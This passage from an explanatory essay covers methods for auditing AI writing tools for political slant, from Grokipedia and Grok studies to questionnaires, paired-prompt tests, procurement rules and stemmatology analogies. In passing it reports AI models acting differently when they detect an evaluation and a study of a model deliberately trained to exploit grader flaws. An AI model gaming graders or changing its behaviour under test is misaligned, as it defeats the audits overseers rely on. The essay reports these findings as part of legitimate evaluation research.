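The cause of the stretching is less clear. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. If so, articles about politicians on the left should be flattering too, but Vlahos and colleagues found them slightly unfavorable on average. They used a worldwide sample and party scores, so their results may not transfer to members of Congress. A biography can also sound more liberal without flattery, because it describes more liberal positions.

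The slope could double without any change in framing. Suppose that a fifth of the sentences in Wikipedia's biographies and two fifths of those in Grokipedia's describe political positions, and that both use equally neutral language. The classifier responds partly to the positions themselves, so the slope would be about twice as steep for Grokipedia. Comparing articles of similar length doesn't solve this, because they can still devote different amounts of space to politics. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't separate taking a side from describing one, and that people would have to label individual sentences to do so. Extra political coverage could still be an ideological edit, but it needs a different remedy from loaded wording.

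They also tested whether Grokipedia favors the candidates Musk supports. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC, a campaign group, spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172. Those of 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money shifted right by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a large extra rightward shift for Musk's candidates, of more than about 0.07, but not a smaller one.

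### Changing texts and missing exemplars

Comparing a Grokipedia article with Wikipedia shows how Grok edited it only if Grok worked from Wikipedia's text, which was less often the case within weeks of the launch. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, followed 1,387 articles about American and German cities. In October 2025, 174 of them credited Wikipedia. By 8 December, after an update to the site, none did. Those 174 articles then differed more from Wikipedia than articles that had never credited it, which suggests that Grok had rewritten them from scratch. The city articles as a whole, however, moved closer to Wikipedia.

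When Grok wrote an article from other sources, Wikipedia is another witness, not the exemplar. If only Grokipedia mentions a scandal, we can't tell from the two texts whether Grok added it to an existing account or took it from a source that Wikipedia's editors never used. An auditor can still measure the difference, and it may mislead readers, but it isn't evidence of how Grok edits.

Findings also go out of date. The average length of the articles that Vlahos and colleagues studied fell from about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version to 6,500 in its second. Koch and Posztos cite a report in the online publication Lawfare that xAI apparently rewrote part of the site in March 2026, the month Vlahos and colleagues collected their articles. The political shifts barely changed after the apparent rewrite. In November, they were 0.125 for the Republicans in the February sample and 0.000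 for the Democrats. Other findings from 2025 would need a new test before anyone could assume they still hold.

Wikipedia also changes over time. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that people edited a page more after Grokipedia published its own version, especially if the two differed greatly. If some of those editors were responding to Grokipedia, the Wikipedia text is no longer independent of the Grokipedia text it is used to audit. An auditor can avoid this by using a Wikipedia revision from before October 2025, but that revision won't cover later events.

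Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found it mildly to moderately more negative about public figures on the right than about those on the left. A shift to the right of Wikipedia could therefore bring an article closer to the middle, take it past the middle, or both. The studies are better evidence of how the encyclopedias differ than of which one is fair.

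### Removing X's instructions one at a time

Researchers studying Grokipedia had only the finished articles, so they could not test whether a lean came from the model, its sources or its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could run that test on "Explain this post" because X had published the instructions. Grok's comments leave the post unchanged, so there are no versions to collate, and the researchers instead counted how many comments supported each side.

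In the same paper as their rewriting experiment, they selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still available on X, with no more than one from any account. Grok explained each post five times, making three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. After accounting for multiple claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

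This gap could arise without any bias if the pro-life posts happened to mention more facts that Grok could confirm. To look for a cause, the researchers removed each of X's four guidelines in turn, keeping the other three, and had Grok explain the same posts again. Because the posts were the same in every condition, they could not account for a change in the gap. Any consistent mistake in GPT-5.4's labels would also largely cancel out.

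A guideline to include only relevant context made the claims more neutral, while one to cite scientific studies made them less neutral. Neither significantly increased the gap between the two sides. Adding the line "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective" to the other three significantly widened the gap, by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 28. Without that line, the researchers found no statistically significant bias, but with only 39 posts on each side, they could have missed a small one.

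The test shows which line was responsible, but not which words in it. "Based" is internet slang, popular on the political right, for stating an opinion without caring who objects. It may have mattered as much as the phrase about mainstream narratives. Removing each separately would show how much each mattered.

Removing one guideline at a time can also miss causes that overlap. If two guidelines each produced the same lean on their own, removing either one would change little, and both would look harmless. Four guidelines have only sixteen combinations, so an auditor could test them all. The researchers tested five: the full set and the four sets with one guideline missing. That was enough to find a guideline with a large effect, but not to show how it interacts with each of the others.

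Even a complete test of the instructions would explain only part of the result. The guideline doesn't specify a side, so the direction of the lean must also depend on what Grok treats as the mainstream view. Another model might respond to the same guideline by challenging pro-life posts. The auditor could check this by giving X's template to several models, as a historian might compare how different scribes carried out the same patron's orders.

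To reconstruct the feature, the researchers sent the published template to Grok as a user message through xAI's API, with web and X search turned on. The live feature may include other instructions or use a different version of the model. The posts were also old and all about one subject. X could check the finding on the live feature by showing some users explanations generated without the line.

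## Political questionnaires, paired prompts and other bias probes

Researchers usually test language models for political bias by asking for their opinions, or having them write about a disputed topic, and inferring a leaning from the response. AI companies publish the results of these bias probes, and the US government now takes an interest in them when it buys AI. These probes don't involve editing, so a tool can do well on all of them and still politically slant the drafts that people give it.

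### Asking a model for its opinions

The simplest probes use political questionnaires written for people. A popular choice is the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some researchers instead take statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. They code each statement as left or right and use the model's answers to place it on a scale.

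Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used 239 statements of the second kind. They had four small open-weight models rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, thirty times over, and converted the average into a score between −1 and +1:

score = (average answer − 4) ÷ 3

An average answer of 5.5, for example, gives a score of +0.5. The researchers treated a stance as clear only if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 0.1 or entirely below −0.1.

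Critics object that the format can create the opinion it is supposed to measure. The Political Compass has no neutral answer, so a model that would normally describe both sides of a dispute has to pick one. Paul Röttger and others showed in 2024 that the results also depend on how the researcher instructs the model to stick to the listed answers. In other experiments that Huang and colleagues cite, paraphrasing a statement could turn agreement into disagreement, and reversing the order of the answers also affected the results.

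Paraphrases often change the meaning slightly, so Huang and colleagues used stricter rewordings. They turned active sentences into passive ones, replaced "request" with "make a request for", and moved the emphasis with constructions such as "It is the vaccination certificate that…". In the smallest Gemma model, these rewordings typically shifted the answer by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. Answers to two statements on entirely different policies typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points, so changing the grammar alone had up to about half the effect of changing the policy. Random variation between repeated answers was smaller. In the larger Qwen model, the rewordings shifted answers by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

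The researchers also reversed the meaning of each statement, for instance by adding "not", and these reversals caused the most contradictions. A model might agree that event organizers should be able to demand a vaccination certificate and also agree that they should not. Depending on the model and the type of rewording, up to 27% of the pairs with two clear answers were inconsistent.

These results may overstate the problem for the best current models, because the four in the study are small and the larger model in each family was steadier. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" can imply that they shouldn't request anything else.

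Wording also affects the average score on a long questionnaire less than it affects the answer to a single question. If rewording shifts each answer by about one point in a random direction, the average over 239 statements will typically move by only 1 ÷ √239, or 0.06 points. Averaging doesn't remove a tendency that shifts answers in a consistent direction, such as agreeing with whatever the researcher proposes. Researchers can limit its effect on the average by wording half the statements so that agreement is the left-wing answer and half so that it is the right-wing one.

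### Varying the writing request

People more often ask a model to write something than to rate its agreement with a policy. *IssueBench* (2025) is a collection of 2,490,576 realistic writing requests. It combines 3,916 request templates with 212 political issues, each issue worded in three ways. The templates and issues come from records of people's conversations with AI models.

The evidence is the stance of each text the model writes, which can be for, neutral or against. A bias is a consistent tendency to take one of these stances on an issue. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about nuclear energy from different templates, and 700 are favorable, 250 neutral and 50 hostile. No single odd phrase can explain that result, so the objection about wording largely doesn't apply to this method.

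*IssueBench* doesn't determine whether the stance is a fault, and it notes that on some issues people would want a model to take a consistent position. At 300 words per response, one model's responses to the whole collection would total about 750 million words, too many for people to read, so a program has to classify them. The paper reports tests of eight models, but an auditor with less money could draw a random sample of templates for a few issues.

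This probe comes closest to what AI writing tools do, but its requests give the model an issue to write about, while an editing tool starts with someone's draft.

### Grading responses to opposing sides

A model can also be politically biased by helping one side more than the other, whatever opinions it expresses. In the paired-prompts method, the tester sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as asking for an essay in favor of closing a coal plant and another in favor of keeping it open. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task.

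An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both responses and judged whether they were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count against the model. The grader also noted whether each response acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
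| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison is not quite equal because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and the other two models without one. Claude's prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such prompts can make a substantial difference. The percentages also don't show which side received the worse response when a model failed.

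Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own work along with its competitors', so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. Graders will often agree by chance when nearly every pair passes. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The AI graders did better than that, but the human graders may have done little better than chance, depending on how many pairs they passed.

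The two graders' overall scores for the six models had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, and Llama far below the others, this is weak evidence on whether the graders would rank the top four in the same order. AI judges can disagree much more than this, as they did when rating Grokipedia's politicians.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that accepts bland text in place of an argument could also accept an edit that softens a draft.

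The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for each of three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on 14 October 2026. The site found no figures for the number of pairs or the margin of error, so it ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet and Haiku. A judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with a score of 99% but don't confirm it, because a model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true pass rate of about 82% to 98%, and one that passes all 36 could still have a true rate of 90%.

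A test on which every new model scores 99% can still catch a model that has become much worse, but it can no longer distinguish good models from one another. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Those audits concerned safety in general, so the rate for political prompts could be quite different. But a bare request to argue for one party's health policy looks more like a test than a resident's misspelled complaint does.

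### Scoring the kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses a grader to score each response separately. The evaluation has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. On border policy, one charged question refers to "racist border militarization" and the other to the country "being invaded".

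GPT-5 thinking graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. It then gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

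The five faults make the score more useful to developers by showing them what to fix. They also reflect a choice about what counts as bias. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the details of the evaluation don't match OpenAI's language about objectivity. For instance, a model may amplify a user's opinion as flattery, without any political preference. A model that flatters everyone equally would score badly on this evaluation but could pass a paired-prompts test.

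OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Asking readers to rate the slant

Surveys use people instead of an AI grader. Respondents read a model's answer to a political question and rate whether it leans left or right, and the average of their ratings is the model's perceived slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted.

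The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of slant than the Republicans'. The hostile media effect could make a fair answer look left-wing to Republicans, but it would make the same answer look right-wing to Democrats. Democrats also saw a left-wing slant, which suggests that the raters' own politics don't fully explain it. This doesn't show that the answers were wrong, since an accurate answer can favor one side.

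Survey respondents won't notice that an answer omits the best argument for one side if they have never heard that argument. Surveys are also slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model.

### A tool that answers evenly and edits unevenly

Suppose a company's AI tool answers political questions fairly, but the company has used the system prompt to tell it to avoid unproven claims of harm, in order to prevent libel suits. Critics of a coal plant write about harm to health and its defenders mostly write about jobs, so the tool softens the critics' drafts much more often. When an auditor gives it 100 complaints about the plant and 100 defences of similar length and tone, it weakens the main claim in 60 of the complaints and 10 of the defences.

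A questionnaire wouldn't reveal this. The tool would give a neutral answer about closing coal plants, however the researcher worded the statement. The test would require little output, since 30 answers to each of 239 statements come to 7,170 single digits, and it would correctly show that the tool expresses no opinion on the subject.

The requests in *IssueBench* might reveal it if the tool also avoided claims of harm when writing from scratch, which would make its texts about coal plants milder. But the researcher would have to run the tool with the company's system prompt, because the prompt is the cause and a test of the underlying model alone would find nothing.

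The tool would probably pass a standard paired-prompts test as well. Both persuasive essays could be long, well organized and full of evidence, even if one said that the plant "may" cause illness and the other said that closing it "will" cost jobs. A careful grader might notice the difference, but its instructions emphasize depth and helpfulness. A company can collect the 2,700 responses and 1,350 verdicts for the whole test in hours.

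Softening is not among the five faults that OpenAI's test checks for. The closest is dismissing the user's view, which includes putting the user's words in scare quotes, but a softened phrase such as "may be affecting" doesn't openly dismiss anything. The fault of selective coverage doesn't apply when a user has asked for one side, as anyone who submits an opinion piece for polishing has. With 500 responses to grade, this test takes the least work of those that use longer answers.

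Survey respondents who saw only the rewritten complaint would probably consider it fair, perhaps fairer than the original. "May be affecting nearby residents" sounds measured to someone who doesn't know the writer said "is poisoning".

Collation finds the problem because the auditor can compare the rewrite with the original wording. It is also the most laborious method. If two people each spend half a minute on every one of the 1,500 changes in the earlier invented audit, the labelling takes 25 hours in total, and the auditor first has to write or collect the matched drafts. Software can reduce the labour, but the audit then depends on an AI judge again.

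Suppose a second tool argues for closing coal plants when asked but edits both sides' drafts faithfully. The questionnaire and the writing requests would detect its opinion, but collation would find no lean in its edits. Both tools are plausible, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of only .41 between models' stated opinions and their editing shifts.

| Method | Needs an original text? | Unit of evidence | Sensitivity to omission | Scale | Dependence on an AI judge |
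|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | No | A chosen answer | None | Hundreds of statements, repeated many times | None |
| *IssueBench* | No | The stance of a new text | Low | Up to 2.49 million requests | High at full size |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | No | A pair of responses | Moderate, if one side gets fewer arguments | 1,350 pairs | High |
| OpenAI's evaluation | No | A scored response | Moderate, through selective coverage | About 500 questions | High |
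| Slant survey | No | A reader's rating | Low, because readers don't see what is missing | Limited by the cost of respondents | None |
| Collation with counts | Yes | A change to the wording or a claim | High | Limited by labelling | Optional |

The probes cover many cases that collation can't. When someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax plan or write a speech from a one-line request, there is no exemplar to collate the output against. A refusal also leaves no rewrite to collate. If a tool declined to polish 20 of the 100 complaints and none of the defences, a collation of the finished rewrites would miss the tool's most unequal treatment, but a paired test would count the refusals.

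The probes are also easy to repeat. Anyone can send the same prompts to a new model on its release day and compare the results with last year's. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions for this purpose. Audits of rewriting use different drafts, tasks and ways of measuring a shift, so few are as easy to rerun.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by running a paired test with matched drafts instead of requests and asking the tool to polish both. The grader then needs to compare each draft with its rewrite and judge how much of the writer's claim remains. Comparing only the two rewrites could mislead, because a tool that softened a forceful complaint to match a mild defence would seem even-handed.

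### What federal buyers ask vendors to show

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies what to request from vendors.

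Every vendor of a language model has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report output that breaks the rules. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, changes a reseller has made to the model, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. Nothing on the list specifically requires vendors to compare drafts with rewrites, so a vendor could submit an excellent paired-prompts score for a tool that softens one side's documents when rewriting them.

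Two agencies have since issued contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff templates specifying the documents vendors must provide. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, chose softer wording. Its new clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

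The same clause gives the government the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October and covers document and productivity tools built on language models, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That would include many AI editors, so an agency could test one with its own matched drafts. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the output. The vendor of an editing tool could check for such an increase by running the same drafts through the old and new versions and comparing their edits.

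## Tests in which the right answer is known

When collation and a bias probe disagree about an AI editor, researchers can learn which is right by testing both on an editor whose slant they already know. Textual critics had a similar problem when they drew different family trees for the manuscripts of the same text and could not ask the scribes which tree was right. Some researchers therefore had volunteers copy a text by hand, recorded who copied from whom, and tested whether software could work out the tree from the copies alone.

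### How shared errors reveal a common source

Critics build these trees mainly from errors that manuscripts share. In Roelli's handbook, Paolo Chiesa illustrates the reasoning with Seneca's satire about the dead emperor Claudius. In one of the three main manuscripts, a speaker mentions "so many and such" (*ac talibus*) murdered men. The other two manuscripts have *actibus* in place of *ac talibus*, which makes no sense there. Two scribes are unlikely to have written the same nonsense independently, so both manuscripts probably descend from a lost copy that contained it.

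The same two manuscripts also have *nimium*, "a lot", where Seneca wrote *mimum*, a kind of stage show. Chiesa gives this agreement little weight, because any scribe might replace an unusual word with a common one that looks almost the same.

Suppose a scribe makes a particular error with probability *p*. If two manuscripts have a common source, the probability that one scribe made the error and both manuscripts inherited it is about *p*. If they are unrelated, the probability that two scribes made it separately is *p*². The shared error therefore multiplies the odds of a common source by *p* ÷ *p*², or 1/*p*. An error that one scribe in ten would make multiplies the odds by 10, and an error that one in ten thousand would make multiplies them by 10,000. A correct reading that nearly every scribe preserves multiplies them by almost exactly 1, so agreement in correct readings is almost no evidence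 of a common source.

A family tree also keeps critics from counting the same evidence twice. Three manuscripts copied from one lost manuscript provide only as much evidence as that manuscript would. Similarly, if forty websites quote the resident's complaint with "may be affecting" and two quote it with "is poisoning", the forty may all come from a single AI rewrite.

### Traditions copied by volunteers

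Matthew Spencer and three colleagues published an artificial tradition in 2004. Teemu Roos, Tuomas Heikkilä and others later made a large one, Heinrichi, from an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry. According to the University of Helsinki, the organisers and 17 volunteers copied the poem with pencil and paper. Merivuori and Roos report in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* that the tradition has 67 copies. To imitate historical losses, the researchers hid 30 copies and deleted words from some of the other 37. A few copies combined parts of more than one exemplar.

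A program scores a reconstructed tree by taking groups of three copies, X, Y and Z, and checking whether the copy closer to Z in the true tree is also closer in the reconstruction. A perfect tree scores 100%, but a diagram with no connections scores somewhat more than 50%, so a result of 68% is less than 18 percentage points above that baseline.

When Roos and Heikkilä compared ten methods in 2009, the best score on this tradition was 76%. CompLearn, a program that treats two texts as similar if one helps to compress the other, scored 53%. Merivuori and Roos traced part of this failure to missing text, because the program tended to group copies with the same gaps even when they came from different branches. After they filled the gaps with words drawn at random from the other copies, the score rose to 61%. An auditor of AI summaries could make the same mistake, because two summaries that omit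 the same half of an article may look related even if different tools wrote them.

Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, repeated the comparison with a different scoring scale, so the new scores can't be compared with those from 2009. A standard method based on overall similarity scored 67.9%. Maximum parsimony, which looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes, scored 81.7%. Jurczak's own method looks for the groups of manuscripts that are supported by the most shared readings and still fit on one tree. It found twelve trees that were equally good by that criterion, and they scored between 79.1% and 82.3%.

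Jurczak also gave the same data to fifteen language models, with the manuscripts' names removed. Claude Fable 5.2 matched the best methods, averaging 82.5% over six runs, but the other models that produced a tree scored 7 to 30 points lower than Jurczak's method. The models' explanations were often wrong. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight models cited for their groups of manuscripts, and only 41% were readings that the whole group shared and no other manuscript had. An AI judge may likewise identify a slanted editor correctly but cite the wrong edits, so an auditor should check each cited edit against the collation.

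Copying by hand is slow, which limits the number of such traditions. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018) devised an online game, Copystree, in which players create a tradition by copying texts in succession while the software records every step.

### Bédier's objection and mixed sources

With real manuscripts, critics have to judge a tree without knowing the true one. In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier reported that of 110 trees he had collected from editions of French texts, 105 divided into exactly two branches at the top. When a tree has three branches, an editor can follow whichever reading two of them share, but with only two, the editor has to choose whenever they disagree. As Giovanni Palumbo explains in Roelli's handbook, Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously preferred trees that left the choice to them.

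Jurczak found the same pattern in two series of editions of early Latin texts, where 90 of the 94 trees with a clear top division had two branches. The loss of manuscripts can produce this pattern without any influence from editors, because whole branches disappear, but it may not explain all of it. Jurczak cites simulations of copying and loss from *On the transmission of texts* (2025), in which 65% of the trees had two branches at the top, compared with 77% of the 117 trees that editors drew for Old French romances.

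Coincidence may account for some of the difference. If three scribes copy the same lost manuscript independently, the true tree has three branches. But two of the scribes may happen to drop the same small word, and a method that looks for the best-supported tree will then put their two copies together on one branch. Such coincidences are more likely in longer texts. To avoid this error, Jurczak accepts a group only if its members share more readings than chance would produce. Someone tracing copies of an AI-edited text needs the same rule.

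Jurczak then tested whether the variants that editors had printed supported the top division in the editors' own trees. Fourteen texts met criteria that Jurczak had fixed in advance. The variants supported the top division in four of them, contradicted it in four and were inconclusive in six. The variants contradicted most random divisions of the same manuscripts, so the editors weren't simply guessing. The smaller groups further down the trees were generally more secure.

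Shared readings also don't show where a tree begins. Bédier's doubts grew out of his work on the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a medieval French poem that survives in seven manuscripts. Jurczak found that these manuscripts form clear groups, but that the tree's starting point depends on which readings the editor takes as original. An auditor who has the draft already knows the starting point.

Copies made from several sources are harder to handle. A scribe with two exemplars can use each to correct the other's errors. Chiesa points out that the resulting copy may look like the best one, because the errors that would reveal its origin have disappeared. Paul Maas thought the problem had no remedy. Jurczak's method lists readings that don't fit the tree, which may indicate mixed sources, but doesn't model the mixing. Roos describes a program, PhyloDAG, that allows a copy to have two parents, but it works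 reliably only with up to 20 or 30 texts.

A writer can easily ask two AI tools for a rewrite and combine the best sentences from each. An auditor who later finds the result online may have no way to tell which tool softened the argument.

### Recovering a draft from slanted rewrites

*Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) used AI models as the copyists. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 short news items about invented events, such as a committee repealing economic sanctions, and six other models paraphrased each item. In a second experiment, the six models rewrote the items with a planted slant, three always taking a negative point of view and three a positive one.

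The researchers tested whether they could recover the original from the rewrites alone. They converted every text into an embedding and used the median of the rewrites' embeddings as an estimate of the original's. They then measured the cosine similarity between this estimate and the original's actual embedding, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was 0.961 for the neutral paraphrases and 0.980 for the slanted rewrites.

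Both scores are high, but the slanted rewrites were closer to the originals than the neutral ones were. An auditor who treated low similarity as a warning sign would have suspected the neutral set. The pattern also appeared in individual models. GPT-4o mini's slanted rewrites, for example, averaged 0.963 and its neutral ones 0.899. Only Llama 3's slanted rewrites were noticeably further from the originals than its neutral ones. The researchers used 20 different prompts to vary the neutral rewrites, which may therefore have changed more of the wording.

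A simplified example shows how a change of stance can have so little effect on the score. If an embedding had only three numbers, for subject, stance and style, a draft might be at (1, 0.1, 0). A rewrite at (1, −0.1, 0) would reverse the stance, yet its cosine similarity to the draft would be 0.98. A rewrite at (1, 0.1, 0.3) would keep the stance and change the style, but its score would be lower, at 0.96. Real embeddings have far more numbers, and none has such a simple meaning, but a large component for the shared subject can outweigh a small change of stance in the same way.

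The balance of slants probably helped the median too. Three models slanted their rewrites in each direction, so the slants partly cancelled out. If all six had slanted the same way, the median would have moved with them. Each model had only one slant, so the results can't separate the slant's effect from the model's own habits. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues tested the recovery of originals and didn't ask anyone to identify the slanted rewrites, so the experiment gives no rate of hits or false alarms.

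### Tracing a model's origin by its mistakes

Developers often make a new model by retraining, merging or compressing an existing one. *Stemma* uses the logic of shared errors to test whether a suspect model descends from a particular source model.

The researchers gave the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and looked for wrong answers that it gave confidently, repeated when the options were reordered, and did not share with an unrelated model. The best 40 questions formed the model's fingerprint. The suspect model then answered each of these questions with the options in four different orders, and its score was the share of its answers that matched the source's.

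The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs. When the researchers used 40 random questions instead, it identified only 14.3%. Using random questions that the source model had answered wrongly raised this to 43.9%, and choosing stable and unusual mistakes raised it to 87.8%. Like textual critics, the researchers had to find errors such as *actibus* and ignore those such as *nimium*.

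Even a false alarm rate of 1% can be too high when few of the tested models are related to the source. If an auditor tests 100 models and only two are related, the test would produce about 1.8 correct matches and 1 false alarm on average, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. The researchers advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation. They also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test. A match is not evidence of how a model edits, because a company can retrain an even-handed model to favor one side.

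Unrelated AI editors often make the same changes. Van Nuenen found that three models shifted all 13 of his measures of style in the same direction. If tools from three companies all replace "is poisoning" with "may be affecting", each could have made the change independently, as with *nimium*, perhaps because the models learned from similar text. The change therefore doesn't show that the companies share a model, or which tool edited an anonymous complaint. To identify the tool, an auditor would have to run all the likely candidates on the same drafts and look for changes that one makes often and the others rarely.

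Shared habits also make it risky to reconstruct a lost draft by majority vote. If three tools each independently soften a certain kind of claim 60% of the time, at least two will soften it in 64.8% of cases, so the majority will be wrong more often than a single tool. By contrast, if three scribes each make a particular slip once in 100 copies, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Writers also can't avoid a change that every tool makes by switching tools.

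### Searching for an aim trained into a model

AI researchers have also trained hidden aims into models and challenged others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group led by Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Four teams examined the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

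*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, reports that AI agents given the same task found the aim 13% of the time in a single investigation, and 42% of the time when the findings of many investigations were combined.

The planted aim in these experiments had nothing to do with politics, and the investigators weren't examining edits. All four human groups also studied the same model, so the exercise couldn't show how often a group would report a hidden aim in a model that had none. Most people who audit a commercial writing tool, like the fourth group, can see only what the tool produces.

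### Comparing collation with bias probes

Nobody appears to have run a similar test on AI editors. It would need some editors with a slant of known size and others without one. For example, the organisers could make 120 editors from the same model:

| Editors | Effect on drafts | Answers to political questions | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary | Weaken 20% of claims on each side | Balanced | No slant in edits |
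| 20 heavy-handed | Weaken 50% of claims on each side | Balanced | No slant in edits |
| 20 opinionated | Weaken 20% of claims on each side | Favor one side | No slant in edits |
| 60 slanted | Weaken 20% of one side's claims and 25%, 30% or 40% of the other's | Balanced in half, one-sided in half | Slant in edits |

The heavy-handed editors would show whether auditors mistake extensive editing for bias. The opinionated ones would show whether auditors mistake a model's stated views for a slant in its edits. Half of the slanted editors would also express one-sided opinions, because the test would favor collation if bias probes could not detect any of the slants.

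The organisers could plant the slants with system prompts in some editors and with further training in others. Tsirtsis and colleagues changed the slant of rewrites with prefixes such as "You strongly support liberal views", but an instruction doesn't guarantee how large the effect will be. The organisers would therefore have to run each editor on many drafts, have people label the changes without knowing which editor made them, and adjust the editor until it had the intended slant. The auditors would then use different drafts.

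Someone who takes no part in the audits would give the editors random labels. One team would use collation and another bias probes, each with the same number of requests and hours of work. Neither team would see the system prompts or know how many editors were slanted. Before learning the answers, each team would score how slanted each editor appears and name the side the editor favors.

Scores make it possible to compare teams fairly. The organisers could set each team's threshold so that it wrongly accused 3 of the 60 editors without a slant, and then count the slanted editors for which the team had also named the correct side. Without this limit on false accusations, a team could catch all 60 slanted editors by calling every editor slanted.

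The test needs many editors without a slant, because the false alarm rate is hard to measure in a small sample. A team that accused none of 20 such editors could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 14%. If it accused none of 60, the upper limit would fall to about 5%.

The test also needs enough drafts. Suppose an editor weakens 20% of the claims on one side and 30% of those on the other, and each draft makes one main claim. With 100 drafts from each side, a comparison at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. With 400 from each side, it would do so about 91% of the time. If the collation team missed this slant with 100 drafts from each side, they probably had too little data, so the result wouldn't show that collation doesn't work.

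The organisers should report separate results for the slanted editors that answer political questions evenly. Collation should have its greatest advantage over the bias probes with these editors. If the probes caught them just as often, the extra labour of collation would be hard to justify. A third team could add the harder-reading principle to collation, to test whether the principle helps detect anything that counting one-sided changes misses.
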